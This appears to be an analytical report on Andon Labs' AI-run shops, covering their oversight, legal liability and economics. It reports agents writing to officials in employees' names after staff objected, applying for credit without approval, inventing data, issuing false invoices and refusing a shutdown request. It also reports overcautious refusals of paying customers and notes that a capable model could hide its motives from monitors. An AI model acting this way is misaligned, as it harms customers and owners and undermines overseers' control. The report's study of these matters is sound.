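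## Who supervises the agents, and who answers for their mistakes?

Andon Labs' staff and a second set of AI models supervise the agents, mostly by reviewing the agents' past actions. The companies that own the businesses are legally responsible for what the agents buy, promise and say, whether or not anyone was supervising them.

### What the monitors can see

In August 2025, when Andon Labs had seven vending machines, its staff could still read almost every conversation with a customer. A person who knows the business notices things that software may miss, such as an agent mentioning a colleague who doesn't exist. But agents also produce reasoning, tool calls and messages to each other, and Andon Labs found that its staff could not keep up with all of it.

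The company therefore added oversight agents, AI models that read the business agents' messages as they appear and report clear misconduct or harmful content. To save money, an oversight agent reads only a short stretch of messages at a time. The stretches overlap so that nearby related messages are checked together. If each stretch contains 20 messages and shares five with the next, any two messages up to five places apart will appear together in at least one stretch, but two messages 20 or more places apart never will. With this overlap, the oversight agent has to read about a third more text.

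This works for problems that are visible in the wording, such as a threat or an offer of illegal goods, but it works badly for checking facts. If an agent tells a customer on Thursday that it ordered his headphones on Monday, the oversight agent would need Monday's messages or the purchase records to tell whether that is true. Andon Labs acknowledges that in many cases these monitors can't verify what an agent says. Giving them access to the shop's records might help more than giving them longer stretches to read.

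The company also reviews the agents' history periodically. It exports the history in overlapping chunks and asks a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers) to look for misbehaviour. Each chunk is as long as the model can take in. This review is much more likely to find that nobody ordered any headphones on Monday, but by then the customer may have waited a week for them. It can also reveal slow patterns, such as a manager repeatedly excusing late arrivals. Even a complete trace contains only what reached the agent, so a reviewer who saw the forged board documents from the Wall Street Journal test might have believed them too.

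Andon Labs also tries to find out what the agents are aiming for. Besides the daily message about goals, its software lets agents write private notes and tells them that nobody else can see these, although the company reads them. It also instructs reasoning models to summarise their reasoning, because some would otherwise produce only tool calls. These methods work best on an agent that isn't trying to hide its aims. An agent that had started to care more about customers' "trust" scores than about profit, for example, would probably write this down openly. Andon Labs concedes that a more capable model could work out which of its outputs people monitor and keep its real motives out of them. The private notes may also become less useful, since the company described how it uses them in a public report that later models may have been trained on.

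An alarm helps only if someone responds to it in time, which is unlikely when agents talk to each other all night.

### Which approvals disappeared

Human approval can stop a mistake before it happens. Andon Labs relied on this approval for the office machines in 2025, but relaxed some of these controls when it gave later agents payment cards and working email accounts.

Andon Labs' operations team still approves significant purchases at the boutique, according to Moneywise. Petersson therefore exaggerates when he says in the same article that Luna, the boutique's agent, has "full autonomy" apart from the lease. Luna's claim in *On Running a Real Business* that it placed orders without prior approval could still be true if the orders were too small to count as significant. Blockchain News' *Luna AI Runs A Retail Store* repeats a claim that Luna applied for a line of credit without human approval.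 If this second-hand claim is correct, Luna could try to borrow money without the approval it needs for significant purchases.

| Step | Office machines, August 2025 | Boutique and café, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying stock | A person placed the order | The agent orders, and staff approve significant purchases at the boutique |
| Writing to outsiders | A person could stop the email | The café's agent wrote to a licensing authority in employees' names |
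| Signing long contracts | No known case | Andon Labs signed the leases, and the café's agent arranged three years of electricity |
| Applying for credit | No known case | The boutique's agent applied, reportedly without approval |
| Dismissing staff | The agents had no staff | People reviewed the boutique agent's recommendation and carried it out |

A spending limit can miss a large commitment made up of small payments. If electricity cost the café 1,500 kronor a month, a three-year contract would total 54,000 kronor, but no monthly bill would exceed a limit of 5,000. A limit would also have missed the ten separate orders that the café's agent, Mona, placed with one supplier within 48 hours.

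Dropping the review of emails seems to have been the bigger mistake. Mona kept writing to officials in employees' names even after Andon Labs objected, so nobody can have been reliably checking its messages before they went out. A reviewer could have noticed the wrong name in a few seconds.

### Is human approval a "mirage"?

Andon Labs says on Y Combinator that safety from humans in the loop is "a mirage", partly because of the number of decisions people would have to check. According to Luna, it makes dozens of decisions a day. Suppose it makes 40, and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take a manageable 80 minutes a day for one shop. For a thousand shops, it would take about 1,330 hours a day, or about 167 people working eight-hour days.

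*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) makes a similar point about banks and hospitals. Storing every step an agent takes quickly becomes too expensive, and automated checks also cost money. Anthropic found that one kind of real-time filter could add more than 20% to the cost of running a model. A 20% increase in the boutique's AI bill of about $20,000 would be about $4,000, or a fifth of its total sales by September.

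The other difficulty is that staff may soon stop reading alarms carefully if most of them are false. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% report burnout. Even a fairly accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if real problems are rare. Suppose an oversight agent checks 10,000 stretches of messages a week, of which ten contain a real problem. If it catches eight of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, staff receive about 108 alarms, of which 100 are false.

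The same can happen with approvals. An opinion article in Military Times (2026) describes a machine that produced so many errors, most of them meaningless, that its operators got used to restarting it dozens or hundreds of times a day. When it really malfunctioned, one operator restarted it several times and unknowingly delivered repeated overdoses. Someone who is used to approving every order for napkins might approve a bad order out of habit.

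Human approval makes the most sense when it covers only a few important steps. In its 2025 report, Andon Labs planned to keep a person in the loop for high-stakes tool calls until it was certain that its models and controls could withstand manipulation. If only one in 20 of the decisions in the example above needed approval, a thousand shops would need about eight reviewers instead of 167.

The company's two positions are compatible if the first is about a future with very many AI-run businesses and the second about the present. But the agents received cards before Andon Labs had shown that they could resist manipulation, and in 2026 the café's agent still agreed to a 99% discount. The company may have accepted small losses to find out what an agent does without supervision, which is a reasonable aim for a research project but would not be a reason for an ordinary owner to accept them.

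The businesses' record so far supports selective approval. People stopped the email to MIT and the sale of MacBooks for $5, and an employee's warning ended the onion contract. The errors that got through, such as the eggs and the gloves, mostly cost little. But the record covers only a handful of businesses with an unusually attentive owner, so it doesn't show whether approvals would still work in thousands of businesses.

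How a company decides which steps are important also matters. A price limit would not have caught the emails in employees' names or the drawing of a street that Mona had never seen. Willison's rule, that a person should approve whatever affects outsiders, would have covered both, but it would also cover many routine emails to suppliers. A workable compromise might be for a person to check the first message to any new recipient and everything sent to a public authority.

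### Opening the platform to others

On 14 September 2026, Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets other people have agents run a business. It gives the agents email, a telephone, a browser, banking and a secure computing environment. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, the user sets a general direction, and an agent called Andonos passes tasks to the other agents, keeps them on course and sends the user updates. Users can intervene at any level but don't have to.

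Pion is a research preview with a waiting list, and Andon Labs offers some teams grants to test it. The company had developed Pion internally for more than a year and uses it to run its vending machines, shop, café and radio stations. iXBT describes these projects as loss-making, but that seems too broad because Andon Labs says the office vending machines have become profitable.

*Andon Labs lance Pion*, an article that includes a French translation of the announcement, traces the company's reasons for releasing Pion to its early work, when it tested models only for dangerous abilities, such as removing their own safeguards or running large phishing campaigns. Andon Labs worried most that an AI could acquire resources on its own by running businesses. An AI with its own goals could use a company to raise money for them. Andon Labs says its staff greet each new record in the simulated vending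 business with both horror and fascination.

Pion gives agents more opportunities to behave in the ways that worried Andon Labs. Andon Labs defends Pion by arguing that a business with a human in control and a well-aligned model isn't harmful in itself, and that the public and policymakers need to know how much money AI systems can earn. The company acknowledges the risk of uncontrolled autonomous businesses and says automated monitoring remains its top priority.

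This promise will be harder to keep than it was for the vending machines. Andon Labs' staff can recognise a false claim about their own shops, but they will know much less about a stranger's translation business. The user may not notice a false claim either, because the updates come from Andonos, which is also an AI. Users who rely on Andonos alone could be as easily persuaded as Seymour Cash, the CEO agent at Anthropic's office, so they would be wise to check the bank account and read some customers' messages themselves.

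The first detailed results came in early December, from the test in which three models ran 15 loss-making online businesses, each with $1,000 to start with. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that the company set rules in advance: the agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, and they had to give refunds easily and deliver within 24 hours. The three models differed in how much supervision they needed:

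| Model | Average loss per business | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | Asked for human help 21 times and refused to accept websites' terms of service for a business |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | Refused to enter a false birth date on a form |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | Entered invented birth dates twice and promised customers things it did not yet have |

Gemini completed tasks by itself that the other models passed to a person. An owner who judged the agents by how rarely they asked for help would therefore have preferred Gemini, even though it made up birth dates. Rules also caused problems. Astra read the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor it could have served in time.

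### Can an AI be responsible for a shop?

TBS Graduates' *AI manages Swedish café while humans still brew the coffee* quotes a critic of the café asking who would be responsible if problems occurred. Luna has given two different answers for the boutique. In its own post, Luna wrote that if the store failed, the failure would be Luna's. But it told Sherwood News that Andon Labs had built both Luna and the shop's infrastructure, "so they own the outcome".

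The second answer is legally correct. A language model can't own property, sign a lease or appear in court, and it has no money of its own to pay a debt. In 2015, the legal scholar Shawn Bayern proposed a partial way round this. He argued that under some American company laws, a founder could create a limited liability company, bind it to follow a program's decisions and then leave it without any members. But the company would still own the shop, and a customer would sue the company. Many states also dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days.

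Andon Labs owns the businesses, though the boutique is formally part of a subsidiary. The subsidiary may limit what an unpaid supplier can collect, since a parent company doesn't normally owe its subsidiary's debts. Andon Labs would still owe whatever it had signed for, such as the lease, and a court could hold it liable for its own careless supervision.

### Contracts and absurd prices

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, so Luna and Mona don't qualify. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* (2006), which courts often consult, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under California's version, software can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed the terms. If Luna orders 1,000 toilet-seat covers, the business has to pay for them.

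A company can sometimes cancel a sale made at an obviously wrong price. In *Donovan v. RRL Corporation* (2001), California's Supreme Court let a dealer cancel the sale of a used Jaguar because a newspaper had mistakenly advertised it for $25,995, about $12,000 too little. The owner of a vending machine that sold a Tesla Cybertruck for $1 would probably have an even better case. A company can also cancel a contract if the customer deceived it, so customers who used forged documents to get free goods might have to return them.

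But these rules don't protect a company from ordinary bad judgement. If an agent sells a tungsten cube for slightly less than it cost, the customer can keep the cube. Likewise, a bakery that receives an order for too much bread may have no reason to suspect a mistake.

Deciding who made the mistake is harder when no person took part in the sale. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court dealt with programs that had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The court looked at what the programmer had known when writing the trading software, and ruled that the exchange had no right to reverse the trades. This test fits language models poorly, because nobody writes their pricing rules line by line.

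The United Nations' trade law commission proposed a more suitable rule in its 2024 model law on automated contracting. The model law attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it, with an optional exception. Under the exception, the other party can't rely on an action if they knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it. This exception would cover the Cybertruck but not the bread. The model law applies only in countries that adopt it.

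### False statements, tax and food

Companies also answer for what their software tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but a California law in force since January 2026 has a similar effect. Under that law, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, or that someone else shares the blame.

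By the same reasoning, a customer who had paid into the Venmo account that Claudius invented could probably have demanded the goods or a refund from the business. The shop gave the payment instructions, so it should bear the loss.

Duties to the state work in much the same way. A Californian retailer owes sales tax even if its agent left it out of the price. Under the EU's General Food Law of 2002, whoever controls a food business must ensure that it complies, so the café's owner would still be responsible for a bad sandwich if Mona caused the problem. The owner must also have a working food safety system, even though the baristas are the first to notice spoiled food.

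The law is less clear where an offence requires intent, as fraud normally does. If an agent lies to a supplier and no person knew or wanted it to, a prosecutor may struggle to prove fraud, though the supplier can still sue the company for its losses. Keeping traces matters because they can show whether staff saw an alarm and ignored it.

With Pion, the user who owns the business may share responsibility with Andon Labs, which supplies the software and promises to monitor it. A customer would normally seek compensation from the business first. The user might then try to recover the money from Andon Labs, and the result would depend largely on their contract. GPT-6.2 Astra's refusal to accept terms of service looks sensible because an agent that clicks "accept" can commit the owner to terms that no person has read.

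## How much do these experiments show about AI in the economy?

Andon Labs is responsible for its shops and also supplies most of the evidence about them. That evidence shows fairly well what kinds of mistakes agents make when they run a business, but it is much less useful for judging how often they make them or whether an AI manager would make an ordinary shop more profitable.

### Marketing or research?

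Barmann, who covers San Francisco for the news site SFist, wrote that the boutique had "no clear purpose for existing" except as marketing for the startup behind it. He called it a stunt and admitted that his own article helped publicise it, but he also thought it might foreshadow how ordinary businesses will work. SFGate's reporter objected to the experiment's design.

Andon Labs gains from the attention. AI Engineer describes AI laboratories as the company's main customers, and a front-page story in the New York Times is valuable advertising for a small firm that sells them tests. Andon Market's home page also lists the news organisations that have reported on the shop, and calls it the city's first "AI-owned boutique", although Andon Labs owns it.

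A shop can be both research and advertising, and Andon Labs' interest in publicity matters most for which incidents the public hears about. An order for 120 eggs makes a better story than a month of correct orders or a small sales tax error, so the published failures are probably funnier than typical ones. Andon Labs' openness about these failures is welcome but only weak evidence of candour, because the failures also bring the company publicity.

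Independent visitors have confirmed some of the main facts. The iter.ca writer saw few customers and two employees who didn't seem to be doing anything, and the New York Times reporter saw the candles.

### One shop of each kind

Andon Labs calls the boutique "a controlled experiment" in a statement quoted in SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). The company means that it watches the shop and can step in. A controlled experiment in the scientific sense would also need a similar shop without an AI manager for comparison, and there isn't one. The boutique's losses therefore can't show how much Luna cost the business, since the rent might have caused losses under a human manager too.

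The customers were unusual too. Axios found that some made a special trip because they had heard about the AI. Elliot Lee, who haggled over the hoodie, joked that he had been trying to "gaslight" it. In a post, Luna quoted a sceptic's objection that the shop's sales prove only that people find AI interesting, and agreed with it.

These flaws don't all push the results in the same direction:

| Feature of the experiments | Likely effect on how capable the agents look |
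|---|---|
| Customers who come out of curiosity | Better, because they raise sales |
| Customers who try to trick the agent | Worse, because they win discounts and free goods |
| No price tags, and a phone call for every purchase | Worse, because some customers give up |
| Backers who pay the rent | Better, because the shop can lose money and stay open |
| Staff who correct the agent | Better, because they stop some mistakes |

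The help from staff is the hardest to assess. Luna told Sherwood News that Leah Stamm handles the finances and some approvals, and that two other people look after the software. It also said it needs the board's approval to spend large sums or to change the opening hours or a policy. That is a lot of support for a shop with three clerks. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna had denied that engineers were "pulling levers behind a curtain". Both accounts could be true, but without a log, nobody outside the company can tell how many of Luna's good decisions began with a person.

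Unrecorded help weakens claims of success more than claims of failure. If Luna negotiated a good deal with an artist, somebody may have suggested the terms. But if it ordered too many candles while several people were watching, it would probably have made the same mistake without them.

The lack of published accounts causes a similar problem. Entrepreneur reported in August that the shop was "down $62,000", while World Journal put the loss at $40,000. The higher figure may be the bank balance mistaken for the loss, since a shop that started with $100,000 and lost about $40,000 would have roughly $60,000 left. Andon Labs could resolve the discrepancy with a one-page financial statement.

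### The founders' reply

Petersson and Backlund told Business Insider during the boutique's first month that they didn't expect it to be lucrative, according to SFist. The shop's lead clerk, Felix Johnson, told Axios, "We're not pushing sales." Backlund told Observer that the world lacks good measurements of AI, and Petersson has said that the parts of a business that an agent can't run are "fine" because they show how far off full automation is.

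Running real shops is a good way to find failures, because a simulation would probably not have included Sweden's electronic ID, a handbook that vanished from an agent's memory or a clerk who was late for 17 shifts. We can learn a lot about what can go wrong from one shop, even a badly designed one.

A weakness of this defence is that if a profit shows that agents are capable and a loss is useful information, no result can count against the project. Stating a forecast in advance would fix this. The boutique's founders did so once, almost by accident, when they correctly doubted the quick profit that Luna had predicted to KTVU. It would help if they also said what they expect from the next model and what result would surprise them.

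Johnson's remark also makes the boutique a less useful test of commercial skill. If the staff aren't trying to sell and the backers pay the rent, low sales are weaker evidence about Luna's judgement than they would be in a shop that had to support itself.

Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* raises a related doubt about the vending machines, suggesting that Anthropic's shop may have become profitable only because its customers tired of pressing for deals. It also describes the meaning of the later simulations as uncertain. A second test in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom would have been more convincing than another simulation. The same journalists could have tried the same forged documents on a newer model at little expense.

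Despite these objections, the claim that agents can do much of the office work of opening a shop still stands, because journalists, artists and employees dealt with Luna directly. The claim that agents make the kinds of mistakes Andon Labs has described also stands. Petersson's claim that people could hardly do better with an office vending machine remains unproven, and so does the claim that a human manager would have saved the boutique.

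### A stronger test

Vending machines would be the best place to start because they are cheap to duplicate. A researcher could sort 20 offices into ten pairs of similar size. In each pair, a coin toss would decide which machine the agent runs, and an experienced person would run the other with the same budget and suppliers. If the agent and the person were equally good, the agent would win each pair half the time. It would win at least nine of the ten pairs only about 1% of the time, so that result would be hard to dismiss as luck.

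Doing this with boutiques would cost $1.8 million a year in rent alone, at the $7,500 a month that Andon Labs pays.

To limit the effect of novelty, the researcher could ignore the first three months of sales and use the same notice on all 20 machines to tell customers that either a person or an AI might be managing the machine. Using the same notice would be honest with customers and would attract curious people equally to both kinds of machine.

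Staff would record every time they helped, how long it took and who started it, because a question from the agent is different from a correction it didn't ask for. By this standard, people started the dismissal at the boutique and prompted Luna to cancel its bottled water. Anyone helping the human managers would keep the same record, since ordinary managers also ask their bosses for advice.

The accounts would include the costs of the AI model, restocking, spoiled goods and the recorded hours of help at a normal wage. The researcher would announce the end date and the measure of success beforehand, perhaps profit after all these costs over one year, so that nobody could end the test early because the results looked good. Andon Labs plans to keep trying new models at the boutique, which makes sense for a demonstration but would make results harder to compare. In a proper test, the agent would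 keep one model throughout, or half the machines would switch models on a randomly chosen date.

Someone other than the agent's maker should publish the results. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue for independent evaluation of a similar company claim. Andon Labs could still supply the software.

Petersson has proposed a cheaper approach. Lichtenberg reports that at a business conference in June 2026, he advised large companies to build a "shadow copy" of themselves, let an AI run it alongside the real company and see where it fails. This would work well for some decisions. A café could have an agent draw up next week's bread order and staff schedule, then compare them with what the café actually needed.

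Shadow testing would work badly for prices. If the shadow agent charges $20 for a mug and the real shop charges $28, nobody finds out how many more people would have bought the mug at $20. The shadow agent also never deals with a customer who presents a forged letter. A company could use this method to rule out a bad agent, but it would need a real trial before trusting one that did well in the shadow test.

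### Does an AI manager have to be good, or only cheap?

Anthropic argued after the first phase of its office shop that an AI manager won't have to be perfect for businesses to adopt it, only competitive with human performance at a lower cost in some cases. The same is true of most technology. We therefore can't tell from a list of funny mistakes whether AI managers will spread, because owners will compare the cost of those mistakes with a human manager's salary.

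The boutique's AI model costs about $3,000 a month. A human manager working 40 hours a week, or about 173 hours a month, would cost about $5,200 at $30 an hour, which is $6 more than Luna pays its best-paid clerk. On this rough comparison, Luna looks about $2,200 a month cheaper.

But a manager in a small shop can also stand at the till. The boutique needs somebody there for about 243 hours a month, and Luna can't do any of them:

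| Monthly cost | Luna as manager | Human manager who also serves customers |
|---|---|---|
| Management | $3,000 for the AI model | $5,200 for 173 hours |
| Clerks at $23 an hour | $5,600 for 243 hours | $1,600 for the other 70 hours |
| Total | $8,600 | $6,800 |

On these assumptions, the human manager is $1,800 a month cheaper, even before the owner pays anyone to supervise Luna. The comparison leaves out payroll taxes and assumes that the manager can do the ordering and scheduling between customers, which would not be difficult in such a quiet shop.

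The owner pays the manager only $7 an hour more than a clerk, or about $1,200 extra a month. For the AI to be cheaper, Luna's bill would have to fall by 60%. This could easily happen. In the simulated vending business, GPT-6 Sol earned nearly as much as GPT-6 Astra for about an eighth of the running cost. A similar reduction would bring Luna's bill down to about $400 a month and save the owner $800.

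Bad judgement could easily wipe out such a small saving. At a 50% margin, $800 is the gross profit on $1,600 of sales, or about two of the boutique's $28 mugs a day. If a human manager could sell two more mugs a day than Luna, perhaps by putting up a sign, the saving would disappear.

Anthropic's argument is stronger for jobs that consist only of management. A buyer who orders stock for 20 shops from an office doesn't serve customers, so an agent that could do the job would save the whole salary. Anthropic's forecast was about middle managers, many of whom have jobs like this. But mistakes in these jobs are larger, since the agent that ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for one shop might order 20,000 for 20 shops.

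The office vending machines fall in between. They need no clerk, but somebody has to restock them whether a person or an AI is in charge. Their sales are too small to support a full-time manager, so an agent might do work that nobody would otherwise be paid to do carefully. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether AI managers would replace many existing jobs or create a new category of businesses. These experiments have so far created a few jobs for clerks and baristas, but they can't show which would happen.

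### How quickly will businesses hand over decisions?

At the June conference that Lichtenberg covered, Petersson gave rough estimates of when AI could replace people in a business: zero years for vending machines, two for a company like Walmart and five for health care. By August, according to Entrepreneur, he was telling the New York Times that the boutique proved businesses shouldn't give AI full control. Both statements could be true if models improve fast enough. But Luna had trouble with the weekend shifts of three people, so the boutique doesn't support the two-year estimate for a company like Walmart, which employs about two million.

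Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect slower change for a different reason. They consider advanced AI a transformative technology, but think that the slow pace at which people and organisations change will hold it back more than any lack of ability in the models. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet in this respect. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to rearrange their buildings and their work around them. The essay also argues that in fields where safety is critical, use lags decades behind invention.

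The café in Stockholm fits this view quite well. Mona could write a permit application in minutes but then had to wait for the police to review it, and it couldn't get the electronic ID that many electricity companies required. A more capable model would have had the same problem with the ID. But Mona's mistakes with eggs and its missed deadlines were the agent's own failures, and reforming Swedish bureaucracy wouldn't have prevented them. The essay's timescale of decades is also probably too long for a boutique that sells candles, where safety isn't critical.

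Petersson's best reply is that new companies don't have to reorganise. At the conference, he argued that the danger for established firms comes from "AI-first" competitors that have almost no staff and could undercut them on cost. His argument has some merit, because a company that starts with agents has no middle managers to persuade and no old procedures to replace.

A business run by AI agents still has to deal with the procedures of outside organisations such as banks, landlords and tax offices, and it has to find customers. The 15 online companies that Andon Labs let models start had almost no internal organisation to slow them down, but a lack of customers held them back, and they made only 12 sales between them. If later models can find customers reliably, Petersson's argument will become much stronger, at least for businesses that exist only in software.

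His forecast for vending machines is the easiest to check. If agents can already replace the people who run the machines, ordinary vending companies should be able to cut costs by using agents now. The machines that Andon Labs has described are mostly in the offices of AI companies, which have other reasons to want one. If a commercial operator let an agent run hundreds of machines in hospitals and railway stations, and kept using it for a second year, that would be better evidence than any forecast.

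Surveys of AI use can mislead because using AI is much more common than letting it decide. A shop owner who asks a chatbot to suggest prices uses AI, but can ignore the suggestion. In the survey MIT IDE described, the managers who called AI a teammate were describing how they think of it, not what they allow it to do. It would be more useful to ask how much money an agent can spend without approval, and whether it can sign a contract or reject a job applicant.

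### When many firms use the same agent

Anthropic warns that if agents run a larger part of the economy, strange episodes like Claudius's could have cascading effects, especially if many agents use similar models and go wrong for similar reasons.

Suppose 1,000 shops each have a 1% chance in any month of ordering ten times too much stock. If the mistakes are independent, about ten shops make one each month, and their wholesalers can probably cope. If all the shops run on the same model and the same event triggers the mistake, all 1,000 make it at once, about once every eight years. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but the damage is much greater when they happen together.

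The mistakes can also compound. If a supplier delivered late, a thousand agents might conclude that it had cheated them, as some agents did in the first simulations. If they all cancelled their orders, the supplier could go out of business, and its other customers would then miss their deliveries too.

The experiments have shown the first part of this mechanism on a small scale. Seymour Cash missed many of Claudius's errors, probably because both ran on the same model. When Andon Labs replayed the request for the Nazi song, Grok 4.3 made the same mistake in over 90% of trials, so if a hundred radio stations using it had received that request, most would have made the same mistake. The spread of failures from firm to firm is an inference, because a handful of businesses with one owner can't show whether it would happen. The software around the model is another shared weakness. Andon Labs uses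 basically the same agent everywhere, so one faulty update could disrupt the vending machines, the shop and the café on the same day.

### Agents with their own money, and criminals with agents

Anthropic's other concerns grow as the agents improve. It writes that more intelligent and autonomous AIs may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight. It adds that an AI that could improve itself and earn money without human help would be "a striking new actor in economic and political life".

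Agents have already earned money, but in businesses that people own and pay for. To survive without an owner, an agent would at least have to pay for its own model. The boutique's agent could not have done this. At its target margin, its sales by late June would have left about $6,000 after the cost of the goods. Its tokens cost more than twice that, so it would have had nothing left for rent. An agent running an online business on a cheap model would need to earn much less to cover its costs.

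Fortune's trial also offered a little evidence about control. A member of staff asked the agent to terminate itself and hand over to a human, and it refused. Lichtenberg reports that this gave Petersson visible pause. The refusal may have been right, because the agent had no reason to let any passing customer close the business, and it had just rejected a forged letter. It would be worrying if an agent refused the same order from its real operator, which Andon Labs could test in an afternoon.

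Criminals could use an agent that has no ambitions of its own. Anthropic points out that people who want to finance harmful activities could use an AI manager's skills to make money in the near term. An agent that can open supplier accounts, send invoices and answer the phone for a café could also run a plausible front for fraud.

Qwen 3.8's false invoices in the Bottleneck Labs test show that an agent may attempt fraud without a criminal's help. The company cancelled the invoices, so the test doesn't show that such fraud would make money. None of the shop experiments tested what happens when the owner is dishonest.

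The obstacles that slowed Mona down would slow a criminal's agent too. Banks and authorities ask for an ID because they want a person they can hold responsible. If companies make it easier for agents to open accounts and sign contracts, as the operators of AI-run businesses would like, they will need another way to find out who runs each agent.
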